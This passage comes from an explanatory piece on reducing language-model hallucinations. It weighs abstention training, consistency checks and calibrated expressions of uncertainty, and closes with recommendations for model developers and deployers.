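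A less ambitious target sacrifices far fewer right answers. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, rewarding abstention avoided about two-thirds of Llama's wrong answers but lost 16% of its right ones. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 avoided a similar share of wrong answers and lost a similar share of right ones. The simulation is therefore a good argument against trying to eliminate every error by abstaining, but a weak argument against training models to abstain more.

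Yona and colleagues want models to give doubtful answers rather than withhold them, using words that match the model's internal uncertainty. A model should say it is confident only if it would probably give the same answer again. This keeps useful guesses available but doesn't catch misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will fix them. Readers may also overlook the stated doubt, especially in a long answer.

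A developer training a general-purpose model should probably target honesty about uncertainty first, and reward the model for abstaining when it is very unlikely to be right. The developer can't supply every missing fact, and a model that can judge its own confidence also has a better basis for deciding when to search. A deployer that can't retrain the model should start with search and reliable documents, unless its users mostly ask about things that no document covers.
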